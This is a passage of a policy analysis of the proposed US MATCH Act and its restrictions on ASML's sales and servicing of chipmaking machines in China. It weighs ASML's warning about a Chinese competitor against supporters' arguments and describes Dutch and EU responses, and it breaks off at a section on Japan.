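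At first, Fouquet also questioned the Americans' motives. On 4 September 2024 he told a conference in New York that the restrictions had become more "economically motivated" over time (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"*). He said the case that they were about national security was "getting harder and harder" to make. He expected more pressure from Washington and more resistance from its allies, and hoped the two would reach an equilibrium that gave companies "a bit of clarity, a bit of stability", according to Evertiq. On 7 September, the Dutch licence requirement for the NXT:1970i and 1980i took effect.

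At a Bloomberg conference in London in October 2024, ASML's CEO again asked whether the controls were really about national security, and added a question about their effects, "does it help us or does it hurt us?" (Global Times, *ASML CEO's remarks show growing concerns over US curbs on chip trade*, 2024). He also asked what was right for the Netherlands and for Europe (Bloomberg, *ASML Chief Sees US Pushing for More China Chip Restrictions*, 2024).

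In 2026 ASML mostly questions whether the controls work, rather than accusing the US of protecting its own industry. Fouquet now grants that the concerns behind some limits are legitimate but argues that going further will not address them. This is a better argument to bring to Washington, because it gives people who care only about American security a reason to listen. It also needs more evidence, because predicting a Chinese competitor requires facts about Chinese engineering and about what Chinese companies would have done without the controls, not just some facts about American motives.

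The meaning of "excessive" has also changed. Wennink was warning about controls that left most of the immersion range on sale. After they took effect, Chinese fabs bought more from ASML, and China's share of its sales rose from about a quarter in 2023 to 36.1 percent in 2024. The buyers don't seem to have lost hope, though some were probably stocking up because they expected tighter controls. Fouquet is warning about the loss of every immersion machine at once, so the 2024 sales figures don't show whether he is right.

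### When a factory buys and when it builds

A small calculation makes the logic of the argument easier to test. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. Imagine a Chinese fab that can choose each year between a foreign machine and a worse Chinese one. Let b be the yearly advantage of the foreign machine, from higher yield and lower costs. Let p be the chance that foreign governments cut the fab off that year, and L the loss it would suffer if they did so while it depended on foreign machines. The fab should buy foreign as long as

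b > p × L

If b is 10 and L is 100, the fab buys the foreign machine as long as it puts the chance of a cutoff below 10 percent. At 20 percent, the expected loss is 20, which is more than b, so the fab does better with the Chinese machine despite its faults.

The threshold is b divided by L, so it moves when either of them changes:

| Situation | b | L | Chance of cutoff at which the fab switches |
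|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Chinese machines improve | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| A cutoff would also end servicing | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| The fab has stockpiled machines and parts | 10 | 50 | 20% |

The third row bears directly on the MATCH Act. A ban on new sales stops a fab from expanding, but a ban on servicing also endangers the machines it already has. Even the threat of a servicing ban raises L and makes foreign machines a riskier purchase. The last row implies, less obviously, that stockpiling makes a fab more willing to stay with its foreign supplier. We would expect fabs that fear a cutoff to prepare by buying heavily from ASML, as Chinese fabs have done.

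Fouquet argues that Chinese fabs will keep buying from ASML if they think further export controls are unlikely. But the controls have tightened step by step since 2019, so a Chinese manager has good reason to expect more.

Suppose the manager now puts the chance of a cutoff at 20 percent. If Congress drops the MATCH Act, the estimate might fall to 15 percent, which is still above the 10 percent threshold, so the fab would keep switching to Chinese machines. To get the estimate back below the threshold, exporting countries would have to make a promise that Chinese buyers believed. But neither the Dutch government nor the current Congress can guarantee what a future Congress will do. So Fouquet's reasoning is a good argument against having started with broad controls, but a weaker one against adding to them now.

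Further controls could still make a difference, because some fabs have more to fear than others. SMIC's advanced fabs have been a target for years and probably crossed the threshold long ago. A fab that makes older chips for cars or household appliances has had much less reason to worry and may still be well below it. The bill's countrywide ban would cover that fab too, and would take away its option to buy a foreign machine. ASML's case is strongest here, because the ban would give a Chinese lithography company a large group of customers who now have no particular reason to help it.

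However, this calculation omits an option that counts against Fouquet's argument. A fab can buy from ASML and also pay a Chinese supplier to develop an alternative, as insurance. If the insurance costs 2 a year and reduces the loss from a cutoff from 100 to 60, it is worth having once the chance of a cutoff exceeds 5 percent. The insured fab keeps buying from ASML until the chance reaches about 13 percent. Between those figures, ASML's sales look healthy even though the fab is funding a future competitor to ASML.

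The Chinese government has even more reason to insure itself against a cutoff. It must consider the damage to the whole economy and the armed forces, so even a small chance of a cutoff is enough to justify large subsidies, whatever individual fabs prefer to buy. The controls may have caused the self-sufficiency drive or only strengthened it. But if the state would have paid for the drive anyway, continued sales by ASML could slow it by taking customers from Chinese machine makers, but would not end it.

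### Nvidia's version of the argument

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, and he has long made much the same argument about its products. Like Fouquet, he would prefer China to depend on a foreign supplier. In May 2025 he called the US controls on AI chips a failure because they had deprived Nvidia of much of its Chinese market and encouraged Chinese companies to develop replacements.

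The two arguments have the same form, but they conflict in practice. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, depends on SMIC's immersion machines, so every machine that ASML sells or services for advanced production at SMIC helps create the domestic chips that Huang warns about. A government that wanted China to stay dependent on American AI chips would have a reason to restrict the machines. Keeping China dependent on Dutch machines instead would mean accepting that some of them will be used to make chips that compete with Nvidia's.

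Companies replace AI chips every few years, so they soon feel the effect if a supplier stops selling to them. But a lithography machine can run for decades, and once ASML has delivered one, its remaining influence comes mostly from servicing it. Fouquet has claimed that others would take over the servicing if ASML had to stop. If he is right, selling older machines gives the exporting countries less influence over China than one might expect from the generation gap.

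### How much money ASML has at stake

ASML has a financial interest in this argument. Wennink acknowledged this in 2024, when he described himself as a friend to his customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders. The size of that interest varies from year to year.

China accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to TrendForce. This is higher than the 29.1 percent mentioned earlier, probably because it counts only machines, while the lower figure also includes servicing and upgrades. The share varies widely by quarter. It rose from 27 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42 percent in the third, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. In the second quarter of 2026, China accounted for only 14 percent of machine sales, as TrendForce reported from ASML's results.

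ASML warned investors a year ahead that its China sales would fall steeply, AFP reported in *Dutch tech giant ASML posts stable profits, warns on China sales* (2025). ASML's total sales in the second quarter of 2026 were €9.3 billion. If sales continued at that rate all year, the 20 percent that ASML expects from China would be about €7.5 billion.

China now accounts for a fifth of ASML's revenue, which is the most the company could lose in a year at current levels. The bill would probably cost it less, because it would still allow some dry DUV sales and would not affect existing foreign-owned fabs. Tom's Hardware has put the cost of a DUV export ban at a quarter of ASML's revenue, but that estimate looks too high now that China's share has fallen.

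Servicing is the smaller part of ASML's Chinese business, but its income is steadier because it depends on machines already installed rather than on new orders. Worldwide, ASML earned about €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its total sales. If the two figures for China's share differ for the reason suggested above, ASML earned roughly €8 billion from machine sales to China that year and €1.4 billion from servicing and upgrades there.

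ASML also has plenty of other customers. *The MATCH Act Could Blow a Hole in ASML's Revenue*, a summary for investors, puts ASML's order backlog at €38.8 billion, about a year of sales at the second-quarter rate. The press reported this autumn that the order book was nearly full through 2028. A company that can't make machines fast enough loses less from a ban, because another buyer may replace the Chinese one. But other buyers wouldn't fully replace China, because much of the current boom is in EUV machines. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, and it would need to find other fabs that wanted the ones China could no longer buy.

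Dassen himself has given a reason to expect such buyers. On 22 April 2026, the day the House committee voted on the bill, he urged policymakers to consider chip shortages when deciding on export restrictions. He said chips not made in one place will need to be made in another, according to Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CFO says policymakers should consider chip shortages* (2026). He meant this as a warning about supply, but if production moves from China to other countries, the fabs there will need lithography machines, most of which will come from ASML. In 2023, Citi analyst Amit Harchandani reached a similar conclusion about a narrower ban. He told Fortune that losing the most advanced DUV sales to China would not meaningfully change ASML's long-term growth.

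So the charge of self-interest is fair, but the next few years of Chinese sales are probably not the largest part of it. ASML has more to lose from a Chinese competitor that permanently takes the domestic market and then starts selling abroad. The company's warning still deserves attention, since it knows better than almost anyone what building a chipmaking machine involves. But its interest does affect what it counts as a failure. A Chinese company that makes a decent immersion machine is a disaster in itself for ASML's shareholders, while the US government might accept that outcome if China made fewer AI chips for several years first.

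On the day Dassen warned reporters about the MATCH Act, Fouquet said on ASML's earnings call that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment was still strong and that the construction of new fabs should support it in 2027 and beyond.

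## The case for stricter controls

Supporters of the MATCH Act see China's continued purchases of foreign equipment as the problem. They include the bill's sponsors in both parties, former officials who helped write the existing controls, and researchers at several Washington think tanks. They argue that China will replace foreign machines whatever the exporting countries do, and that its factories already use immersion machines to make AI chips. They also think a lead of a few years matters most while AI is advancing quickly. Finally, they argue that differences between allies' rules weaken security, because equipment still reaches China, and are unfair, because companies in the strictest country lose business.

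### Chinese purchases from the five largest toolmakers

Many of the figures used to argue for stricter controls come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report that the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published on 7 October 2025. The bipartisan committee spent eleven months investigating and obtained sales data from Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the US, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These five companies sell 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment.

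Chinese customers paid chipmaking equipment suppliers, including ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, $38 billion in 2024. That was 39 percent of the suppliers' combined revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022. State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the 2024 sales. Tokyo Electron depended most on China, which provided 44 percent of its revenue, compared with 36 percent each for ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

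The committee also counted ASML's lithography machines by where they went:

| Share of ASML's machines sold to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of ASML's revenue was lower because EUV machines, which ASML can't sell there, cost far more.

Five Chinese chipmakers under US restrictions, including SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. But three of the five went on a US list only in December 2024, after nearly all of these sales. The committee complained that the law allowed the sales, but it did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

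### China would replace the machines anyway

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China will keep trying to build its own chipmaking industry "regardless of any export restrictions or relaxations thereof". The committee cites a Chinese plan from 2015, before the broad controls, that already set dates for domestic immersion and EUV machines. If the committee is right, ASML's sales equip China's fabs without dissuading China from developing its own machines, and ASML will lose the customer once those machines are ready.

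Some of ASML's customers have the same owner as a company that hopes to replace ASML. An agency of the Shenzhen city government owns the chipmakers SwaySure and PST, which buy from all five toolmakers, and SiCarrier, which is developing a wide range of chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines. The committee expects the two chipmakers to use their foreign machines to help SiCarrier improve its own.

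The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) that Chinese engineers already learn from the machines that foreign companies sell and service. CNAS gives no example, and running a machine teaches an engineer only part of how to build one. Learning to correct a lens for heat, for example, doesn't teach an engineer how to make the lens. But a fab with an ASML machine can at least compare a Chinese prototype with it.

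Fouquet claims that a country shut out of the supply chain would double its investment, but the committee also suspects that Chinese toolmakers already have as much money as they can usefully spend. China's national chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds. If so, greater determination in Beijing would not speed up progress much. The committee may be right about money, but toolmakers also need fabs that are willing to use their early machines, and no subsidy fully replaces those.

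Even if China decided long ago to replace foreign machines, US controls may still affect how fast it tries to do so and how much it will sacrifice. CNAS itself says that the controls have "intensified" China's efforts. Supporters therefore need to show that tighter controls would slow China's engineers more than motivate them.

### Immersion machines already make China's AI chips

Fouquet would sell China older machines because, he argues, they keep it well behind. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks this underestimates what the machines can do. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on 20 November, McGuire (2025) said that China could not make advanced chips without the DUV machines it can still buy. China bought 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024,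 compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire expects them to form the core of China's capacity to make AI chips.

The NXT:1980i shows why he and others want countrywide rules, since a fab can use it for ordinary 28 nm chips or, with multiple patterning, for 7 nm processors. Chinese orders for this model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, while orders for the newer models that the Dutch had restricted fell to zero. The buyers said they wanted the machines for older chips, but the committee suspects that some may be going to advanced production, though it does not claim to have traced any. McGuire points to new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that are publicly described as 28 nm plants but, he says, appear to be working on more advanced chips.

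*The Lithography Loophole*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes regulating chipmaking machines by what they can produce, not by "what buyers declare". It warns that a 5 nm process SMIC is developing would give Huawei a "sanction-proof pathway" to AI accelerators close to the best available.

McGuire is less impressed by SMIC. He told Congress that China still could not make anything better than 7 nm chips at scale, and that the gap between the best Chinese and American AI chips was widening. According to the companies' own plans, Huawei's best chip at the end of 2027 will have 4 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's best. McGuire still wants new controls because he thinks the existing ones work, but "not well enough". China can compensate for weaker chips by making more of them, and the number it can make depends on how many machines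 it has and whether they keep running. He adds that the US should accept very little risk of failure because the stakes are so high.

### A lead of a few years

Fouquet's proposed generation gap, which would keep China ten years behind, is much like a policy the US deliberately gave up. In September 2022, a month before the first broad controls, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer sufficient. For advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

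Supporters of the bill want to delay China because they think the next few years of AI are unusually important. The lobbying group FDD Action (2026) wants to deny China the equipment it needs "to contest American AI leadership from 2027 onward". The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, called controls on chipmaking tools "critical to maintaining the U.S. lead in AI computing power" in a statement quoted by Manufacturing Dive. CNAS says controls on machines have a longer effect than controls on chips, which soon need replacing.

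This argument can hold even if Fouquet is right about the competitor. In the earlier example, a ban starting in 2027 gives China a good immersion machine of its own in 2030 instead of 2035. People who agree about Chinese engineering can still disagree about the bill because they expect AI to matter at different times. Someone who thinks AI will change the balance of power before 2030 may gladly accept the earlier Chinese machine, while someone who expects AI to spread slowly, over decades, would care more about who sells lithography machines in 2040.

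McGuire even cites Fouquet's estimate of a ten-to-fifteen-year gap to show how long China would remain dependent on foreign machines.

Over the next few years, servicing may matter more than sales, because Chinese fabs already have hundreds of machines. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but could maintain its 7 nm production for the foreseeable future with ASML's help. A bill that banned sales but let officials license most servicing would therefore restrict Chinese chipmaking much less than its supporters might hope.

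Supporters of stricter controls mostly assume, rather than show, that a temporary lead in AI brings a lasting advantage. A lead would do so if, for example, the leading country could use its AI to speed up further research, but it would matter less if China could copy each advance a year later with fewer chips.

### Allies with weaker rules

In 2024 Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were under US restrictions at the time. Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies were $1.23 billion, and ASML's were $2.98 billion. From 2022 to 2024 the American total fell by 56 percent, while the combined Dutch and Japanese total more than tripled.

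Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, said that this situation "puts American companies last". In the same release from Congressman Baumgartner's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, said the US had borne the costs of controls while foreign suppliers could "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment". "Backfilling" means taking over sales that a stricter country has forbidden its own companies to make. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 came nine to eleven months after the American ones, and the foundation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) argues that such gaps give Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

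McGuire told Congress that the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' sales to restricted companies had more than tripled, while their overall Chinese revenue grew by only 50 percent. He seems to have misread the committee's report, in which 50 percent is the growth in the restricted companies' share of that revenue. If sales to those companies tripled and their share rose by half, total Chinese revenue must have doubled (3 / 1.5 = 2). Restricted companies bought a growing share, but much of the increase came from a general boom in sales to China.

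The complaint about unfair competition also applies much better to Tokyo Electron than to ASML. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition tools, so it can win orders that they had to refuse. No American company makes lithography machines comparable to ASML's, so an ASML sale to SMIC may weaken American policy, but it does not take an order from an American company. The House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledges that US toolmakers do not challenge ASML in its main business.

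ASML's sales can even help American toolmakers. A fab without lithography machines has no use for Lam's etchers, and if China builds fewer fabs, it will buy less equipment of every kind.

Controls on particular companies also leave gaps inside China. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to customers already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies that were on US lists by February 2025 rose by about $2 billion. The committee inferred that Lam may have shifted from restricted customers to others that filled the same role but were not yet listed. It wants countrywide rules so that US officials no longer have to list each new company.

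### What American companies want from the bill

The bill's sponsors talk about protecting American toolmakers, but the toolmakers have been lobbying against it. Freifeld reported in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* (Reuters, 22 April 2026) that Lam, Applied Materials, KLA and Tokyo Electron were all active on the bill. These companies lose sales when governments tighten controls. According to TrendForce, they are looking for ways to reduce the effect on their business because so much of their revenue comes from China.

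American toolmakers would gain if ASML and Tokyo Electron had to follow the rules that already bind US companies, but they would lose if the same law also took away the Chinese customers they can still supply. The House substitute suits them better than the original bill because it dropped the countrywide curb on Lam's cryogenic etching tools.

Toolmakers have sometimes publicly played down their dependence on China. After the 2022 controls, KLA's chief executive Rick Wallace said that if customers chose not to invest in China, it "doesn't matter that much", because they would build the same capacity elsewhere. The committee also quotes Wennink as saying that excluding China from growth would cause at most "a temporary hiccup" before fabs went up in other countries. Supporters of the bill use both statements to argue that the industry can afford to lose these sales.

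Micron, the largest American memory maker, wants stricter controls, and Freifeld's sources describe it as a driving force behind the bill. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, met privately in the spring with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Micron's representatives reportedly argued that China could come to dominate memory chips as it had solar energy, and that this would endanger national security. The company did not respond to Reuters, so this account of its position comes from others.

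Micron has as clear a financial interest as ASML. Its Chinese competitors in memory, CXMT and YMTC, are among the bill's main targets. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that disrupting their production would push up memory prices. That would hurt companies that buy memory for phones and data centres, and would presumably help Micron.

Micron's location may also explain some of the bill's support. The company is based in Idaho and is building a very large plant in New York. Jim Risch of Idaho and Chuck Schumer of New York co-sponsored the Senate bill, and three of the ten original House co-sponsors represent New York districts. One of them, John Mannion, spoke of protecting America's future in "global memory chip manufacturing". This doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it means corporate interests lie behind both sides of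 the debate.

### If China can no longer buy foreign machines

The hardest objection for supporters to answer is Fouquet's argument that a cutoff removes Chinese fabs' last reason to buy foreign equipment. Some evidence supports it. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese companies showed little interest in the more advanced domestic chips and equipment before the allied controls. The controls then "galvanized" governments and industry into developing their own.

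CNAS (2025) responded on 19 December, after reports of a Chinese EUV prototype, to the warning that controls push China to build its own chipmaking machines. It argued that the concern came too late, because China had already been trying to build its own AI industry for more than a decade. It added that a ban on servicing China's existing machines would slow its work on new ones, because some of its few highly skilled lithography engineers would have to stop designing machines to keep the old ones running.

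The point about engineers is plausible for the first year or two, but it is hard to reconcile with the other CNAS argument, that Chinese engineers learn from ASML's servicing. If they learn by watching ASML repair a machine, they would probably learn more by having to repair it themselves.

The House Select Committee on the CCP agrees with Fouquet that toolmakers need customers and engineering feedback, but concludes that controls should be broader. Under limited controls, it argues, Chinese toolmakers have to replace only the few machines that fabs cannot import, and fabs kept running by foreign equipment are ideal places to test the replacements. If the exporting countries withheld nearly all equipment, China would have to replace every kind of tool at once and would have fewer fabs to test them in. To limit Chinese toolmakers' customers abroad as well, the committee would forbid fabs in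 any country that use American or allied equipment from also using Chinese equipment.

Some simple algebra shows how much this reply demands. Let M be the number of machines that Chinese fabs buy each year and s the share that Chinese companies supply. Before a cutoff, the Chinese companies sell s × M machines. Afterwards they can sell to the whole of whatever market is left, M′. They have fewer sales than before only if

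M′ < s × M

In 2023, Chinese toolmakers had about 14 percent of their home market across all types of equipment. If they took all the remaining demand, the market would have to shrink by more than 86 percent before they sold less than they do now. Their share of the market for immersion machines has been close to zero, so a Chinese company with a usable machine would gain from almost any remaining demand. The committee's reply therefore depends more on keeping Chinese companies from making a usable machine than on a lack of customers.

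The committee considers partial controls the most helpful to Chinese toolmakers, which raises a problem for the MATCH Act. Outside the restricted factories, the bill would ban only equipment that China cannot yet make. A fab making older chips would have to find a Chinese replacement for its immersion machines but could keep buying many of its other tools from abroad, which looks much like a partial control. Supporters can answer that the bill targets the machines that are hardest to copy and restricts the parts that Chinese companies need to build them. They would then be relying on the difficulty of the engineering to prevent what Fouquet predicts.

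### How much equipment to restrict

Supporters agree most on immersion machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the broadest ban, covering all equipment that can process wafers 300 mm across. Fabs use this size for all advanced chips and for many older ones, starting at about the 90 nm generation. The committee would allow licences only where a Chinese company already makes a substantial quantity of a comparable tool. McGuire endorsed all its recommendations and pointed out that 90 nm is also roughly the most advanced generation at which China could make chips with only its own equipment.

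A ban that broad would affect chips for cars and appliances as well as AI, and its supporters intend it to. McGuire cites a projection that China's share of the world's older types of chip will rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027, and he fears other countries will come to depend on these Chinese chips. Baumgartner's office says they are already common in American weapons and infrastructure. Supporters can therefore answer ASML's best example, the fab that makes only ordinary chips and has no wish to help a Chinese toolmaker, by saying they want to limit that fab too.

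AEI focuses on lithography, proposing a presumption of denial for all of China and limits on ASML's servicing. The committee's 2025 report was slightly more flexible about servicing than the Senate bill is. The committee suggested that officials could license work needed to protect a controlled machine's integrity, and mentioned lithography as a possible case.

Controls on components would restrict Chinese toolmakers rather than Chinese fabs. Equipment makers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. Japanese and other allied suppliers can still sell Chinese toolmakers parts that American suppliers cannot, which McGuire considers a significant loophole. He and the committee want component controls in addition to a ban on machines. A government persuaded by Fouquet could use component controls alone, to slow a Chinese competitor while ASML kept its customers, but Chinese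 fabs could then go on buying immersion machines to make AI chips.

Controls on named factories do the least damage to ordinary trade but need the most policing. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, testified at the same hearing as McGuire. In The Star's *‘Close the loopholes’* (2025), he supported hiring more enforcement staff and said only two American officers dealt specifically with export controls on China. While McGuire called for countrywide controls, Wolf stressed that closing the gaps depended on working with allies.

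CNAS supports the threat to impose US controls on companies in allied countries, but concedes that those countries' governments have a reasonable complaint. American companies can still sell some advanced AI chips to China, and CNAS calls it "a hard ask" to expect Dutch and Japanese companies to give up their Chinese revenue while that continues. It wants Washington to tighten controls on American chip exports as well.

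## The positions of the Dutch, European and Chinese governments

The Dutch government and the EU object to the MATCH Act mainly because the US Congress would be making the decision. A Dutch minister could share this objection and still believe that a ban on immersion machines would hold China back. Dutch politicians now also object that a ban would be unwise whoever imposed it, and evidence about Chinese chipmaking can help to settle only this second objection.

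### The Dutch campaign against the bill

Prime Minister Rob Jetten, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma and Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen hold that only the Dutch government should license exports from the Netherlands. Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to discuss the bill with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Jetten was still confident of reaching a compromise with President Trump, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026).

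The Dutch government became blunter in November, when the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures, by which one country applies its laws inside another, "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 25 November Berendsen discussed the bill in Beijing with Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. He told reporters afterwards that the most important thing was for the bill not to pass, according to Nieuws.nl's *Berendsen bespreekt mogelijke nieuwe VS-restricties ASML in China* (2026).

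Berendsen's message was less favourable to China than it may sound, because if the Netherlands makes its own decisions on exports, China has no more right than the US to tell it which licences to grant.

The next day Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that he said the bill might leave ASML unable to do any business in China. He was describing a worst case, since the bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs.

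Sjoerdsma also said that if the bill passed, the cabinet would ask Washington not to enforce the law and would work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures (Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, citing Reuters).

A friendly administration could grant that request most easily under the Senate bill, by withholding certification. Under the House texts, it would have to grant licences or enforce the rules loosely. The Dutch need the White House's goodwill in either case, which may be why Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump in person at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

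In Paris on 2 December, before a technology summit hosted by France and the Netherlands, Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Two days later he announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)). Sjoerdsma then cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby officials and members of Congress in Washington, scheduling the talks for 9 and 10 December (Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026)).

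Members of the Dutch parliament back the government, and some want ASML protected at the European level, according to 快科技. One of them, Nicole Maes, called the bill "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy". In early December parliament sent its own letter to Congress.

### Jetten's use of ASML's argument

Jetten has also echoed Fouquet's warning, saying in remarks relayed by 观察者网 that if "we" restrict ASML's access to the world market too much, it will only speed up innovation in China. Parliament similarly argues in its letter that Washington risks undermining the technological lead it wants to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)).

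They probably add this to the argument about sovereignty because an American senator who wants to slow China down has little reason to care who signs Dutch export licences, but would care if the bill helped China.

Jetten's argument also applies to Dutch controls. A Chinese fab that cannot buy an EUV machine has the same reason to look for a domestic one whichever government refused the licence. If restrictions on ASML speed up Chinese innovation, the Dutch restrictions of 2019 and 2023 probably did so too. Like Fouquet, Jetten avoids the contradiction by objecting only to restricting ASML "too much", but neither has explained how to judge what is too much.

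The Dutch government judges export applications case by case, so it can refuse an immersion machine to a fab that makes AI chips and allow the same model for a fab that makes car chips. The bill would rule out both sales. This is a better argument against the bill than one that depends on a forecast about Chinese engineers. But case-by-case licensing works only if officials know what the buyer will do with the machine, and the bill's supporters doubt that officials know this.

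### Why the Netherlands adopted controls of its own

The Dutch government restricted EUV machines in 2019 and newer immersion machines in 2023, partly under US pressure and partly for its own reasons. In Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026), Wennink, who ran ASML both times, attributes the EUV ban to American pressure. Before the 2023 controls, Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, told parliament she wanted to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership.

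Her first aim is close to the American one. Either side could cite her third aim today, since Fouquet and the bill's sponsors each say their own policy would better protect the lead over China.

The Dutch government also had a practical reason to adopt controls, because they let it decide on the licences itself. For instance, by adding the NXT:1970i and 1980i to its control list, it took back licensing decisions about those models from Washington.

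The Netherlands can consistently oppose the MATCH Act after adopting earlier controls, but the record weakens the claim that it decides for itself. Dutch officials have been free to rule on each licence application, but much less free to choose which machines need a licence. They agreed to the earlier controls knowing that the US could act alone if they refused. The MATCH Act would write that threat into law and add a deadline, leaving the Dutch less room to bargain than they had in 2023.

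### The EU's support and its legal tools

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Several ministers raised the US export control bill with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who joined by video, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

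Germany has its own industry to protect, including the laser maker Trumpf and Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines. Zeiss has warned that the US measures would disproportionately burden European companies.

Šefčovič also called Europe's export controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage" (Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026)). If he meant that machines are not reaching China illegally, ASML's list of its EUV machines supports his claim. But the House Select Committee on the CCP was complaining about legal sales, which European controls can allow even when they work as written.

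The European Commission cannot grant or refuse ASML a licence, because that power belongs to the member states. But it has two laws it could use against the MATCH Act.

The older one, the blocking statute of 1996, forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The Commission can add a law to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It added renewed US sanctions on Iran in 2018, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to the American market.

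ASML would be in an even weaker position than those companies. The statute could forbid ASML to obey a US order to stop servicing machines in China, but it could not make Cymer, ASML's Californian subsidiary, ship light sources that the US had restricted. ASML would have to break either European or US law unless the Commission granted it an exemption, which it can do when refusing to comply would seriously harm a company. In September, Berendsen described the statute as a last resort even for protecting the International Criminal Court in The Hague from US sanctions.

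The Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 fits the case better. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state, and the bill would threaten Dutch exports unless the Netherlands changed its licensing. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. The member states decide, within about two months, whether the measure counts as coercion.
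3. The EU tries to settle the matter through talks.
4. If the talks fail, the Commission can respond, for example with tariffs or limits on public contracts and services.

The first two steps alone could take six months, longer than the 150 days the Senate bill gives the allies. But the EU could start early, since its law also covers threats.

The second step needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65 percent of the EU's population. The six governments that opposed the bill on 30 November represent about 45 percent, and they would need nine more. Some of those might hesitate to start a trade fight with the US over one Dutch company. So far Šefčovič has offered Washington closer coordination "through dialogue and on an equal footing".

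### Wennink's charge that Europe failed ASML

Wennink thinks Europe should have acted much sooner. In a podcast that Nieuws.nl reported on 30 November, he said the US recognised ASML's strategic importance about ten years ago, before the Netherlands and the rest of Europe did. In his view, Europe should have used its political weight to tell others that ASML was European and that they should leave it alone.

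Fouquet made a similar appeal in March 2025, telling the Economist that Europe must "decide for itself what it wants" (van Gerven (2025), in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*).

The history supports part of Wennink's complaint. The Netherlands negotiated the 2023 controls with the US and Japan without the EU, and the EU did not add the immersion machines to its common list until November 2025. A joint European position in 2019 or 2023 would at least have made it harder for Washington to press one small country.

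Europe might not have been able to keep the US out altogether. Wennink described ASML as a European company with German, Belgian, Swedish, French and English technology, but he left out the American light sources, which give Washington its strongest hold over the machines. He was right that each side needs the other, since American chipmakers cannot build advanced fabs without ASML. But Europe could exploit that dependence only by threatening to withhold the machines, which would hurt ASML, and Wennink said there was no need to use the company against anyone.

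### Japan

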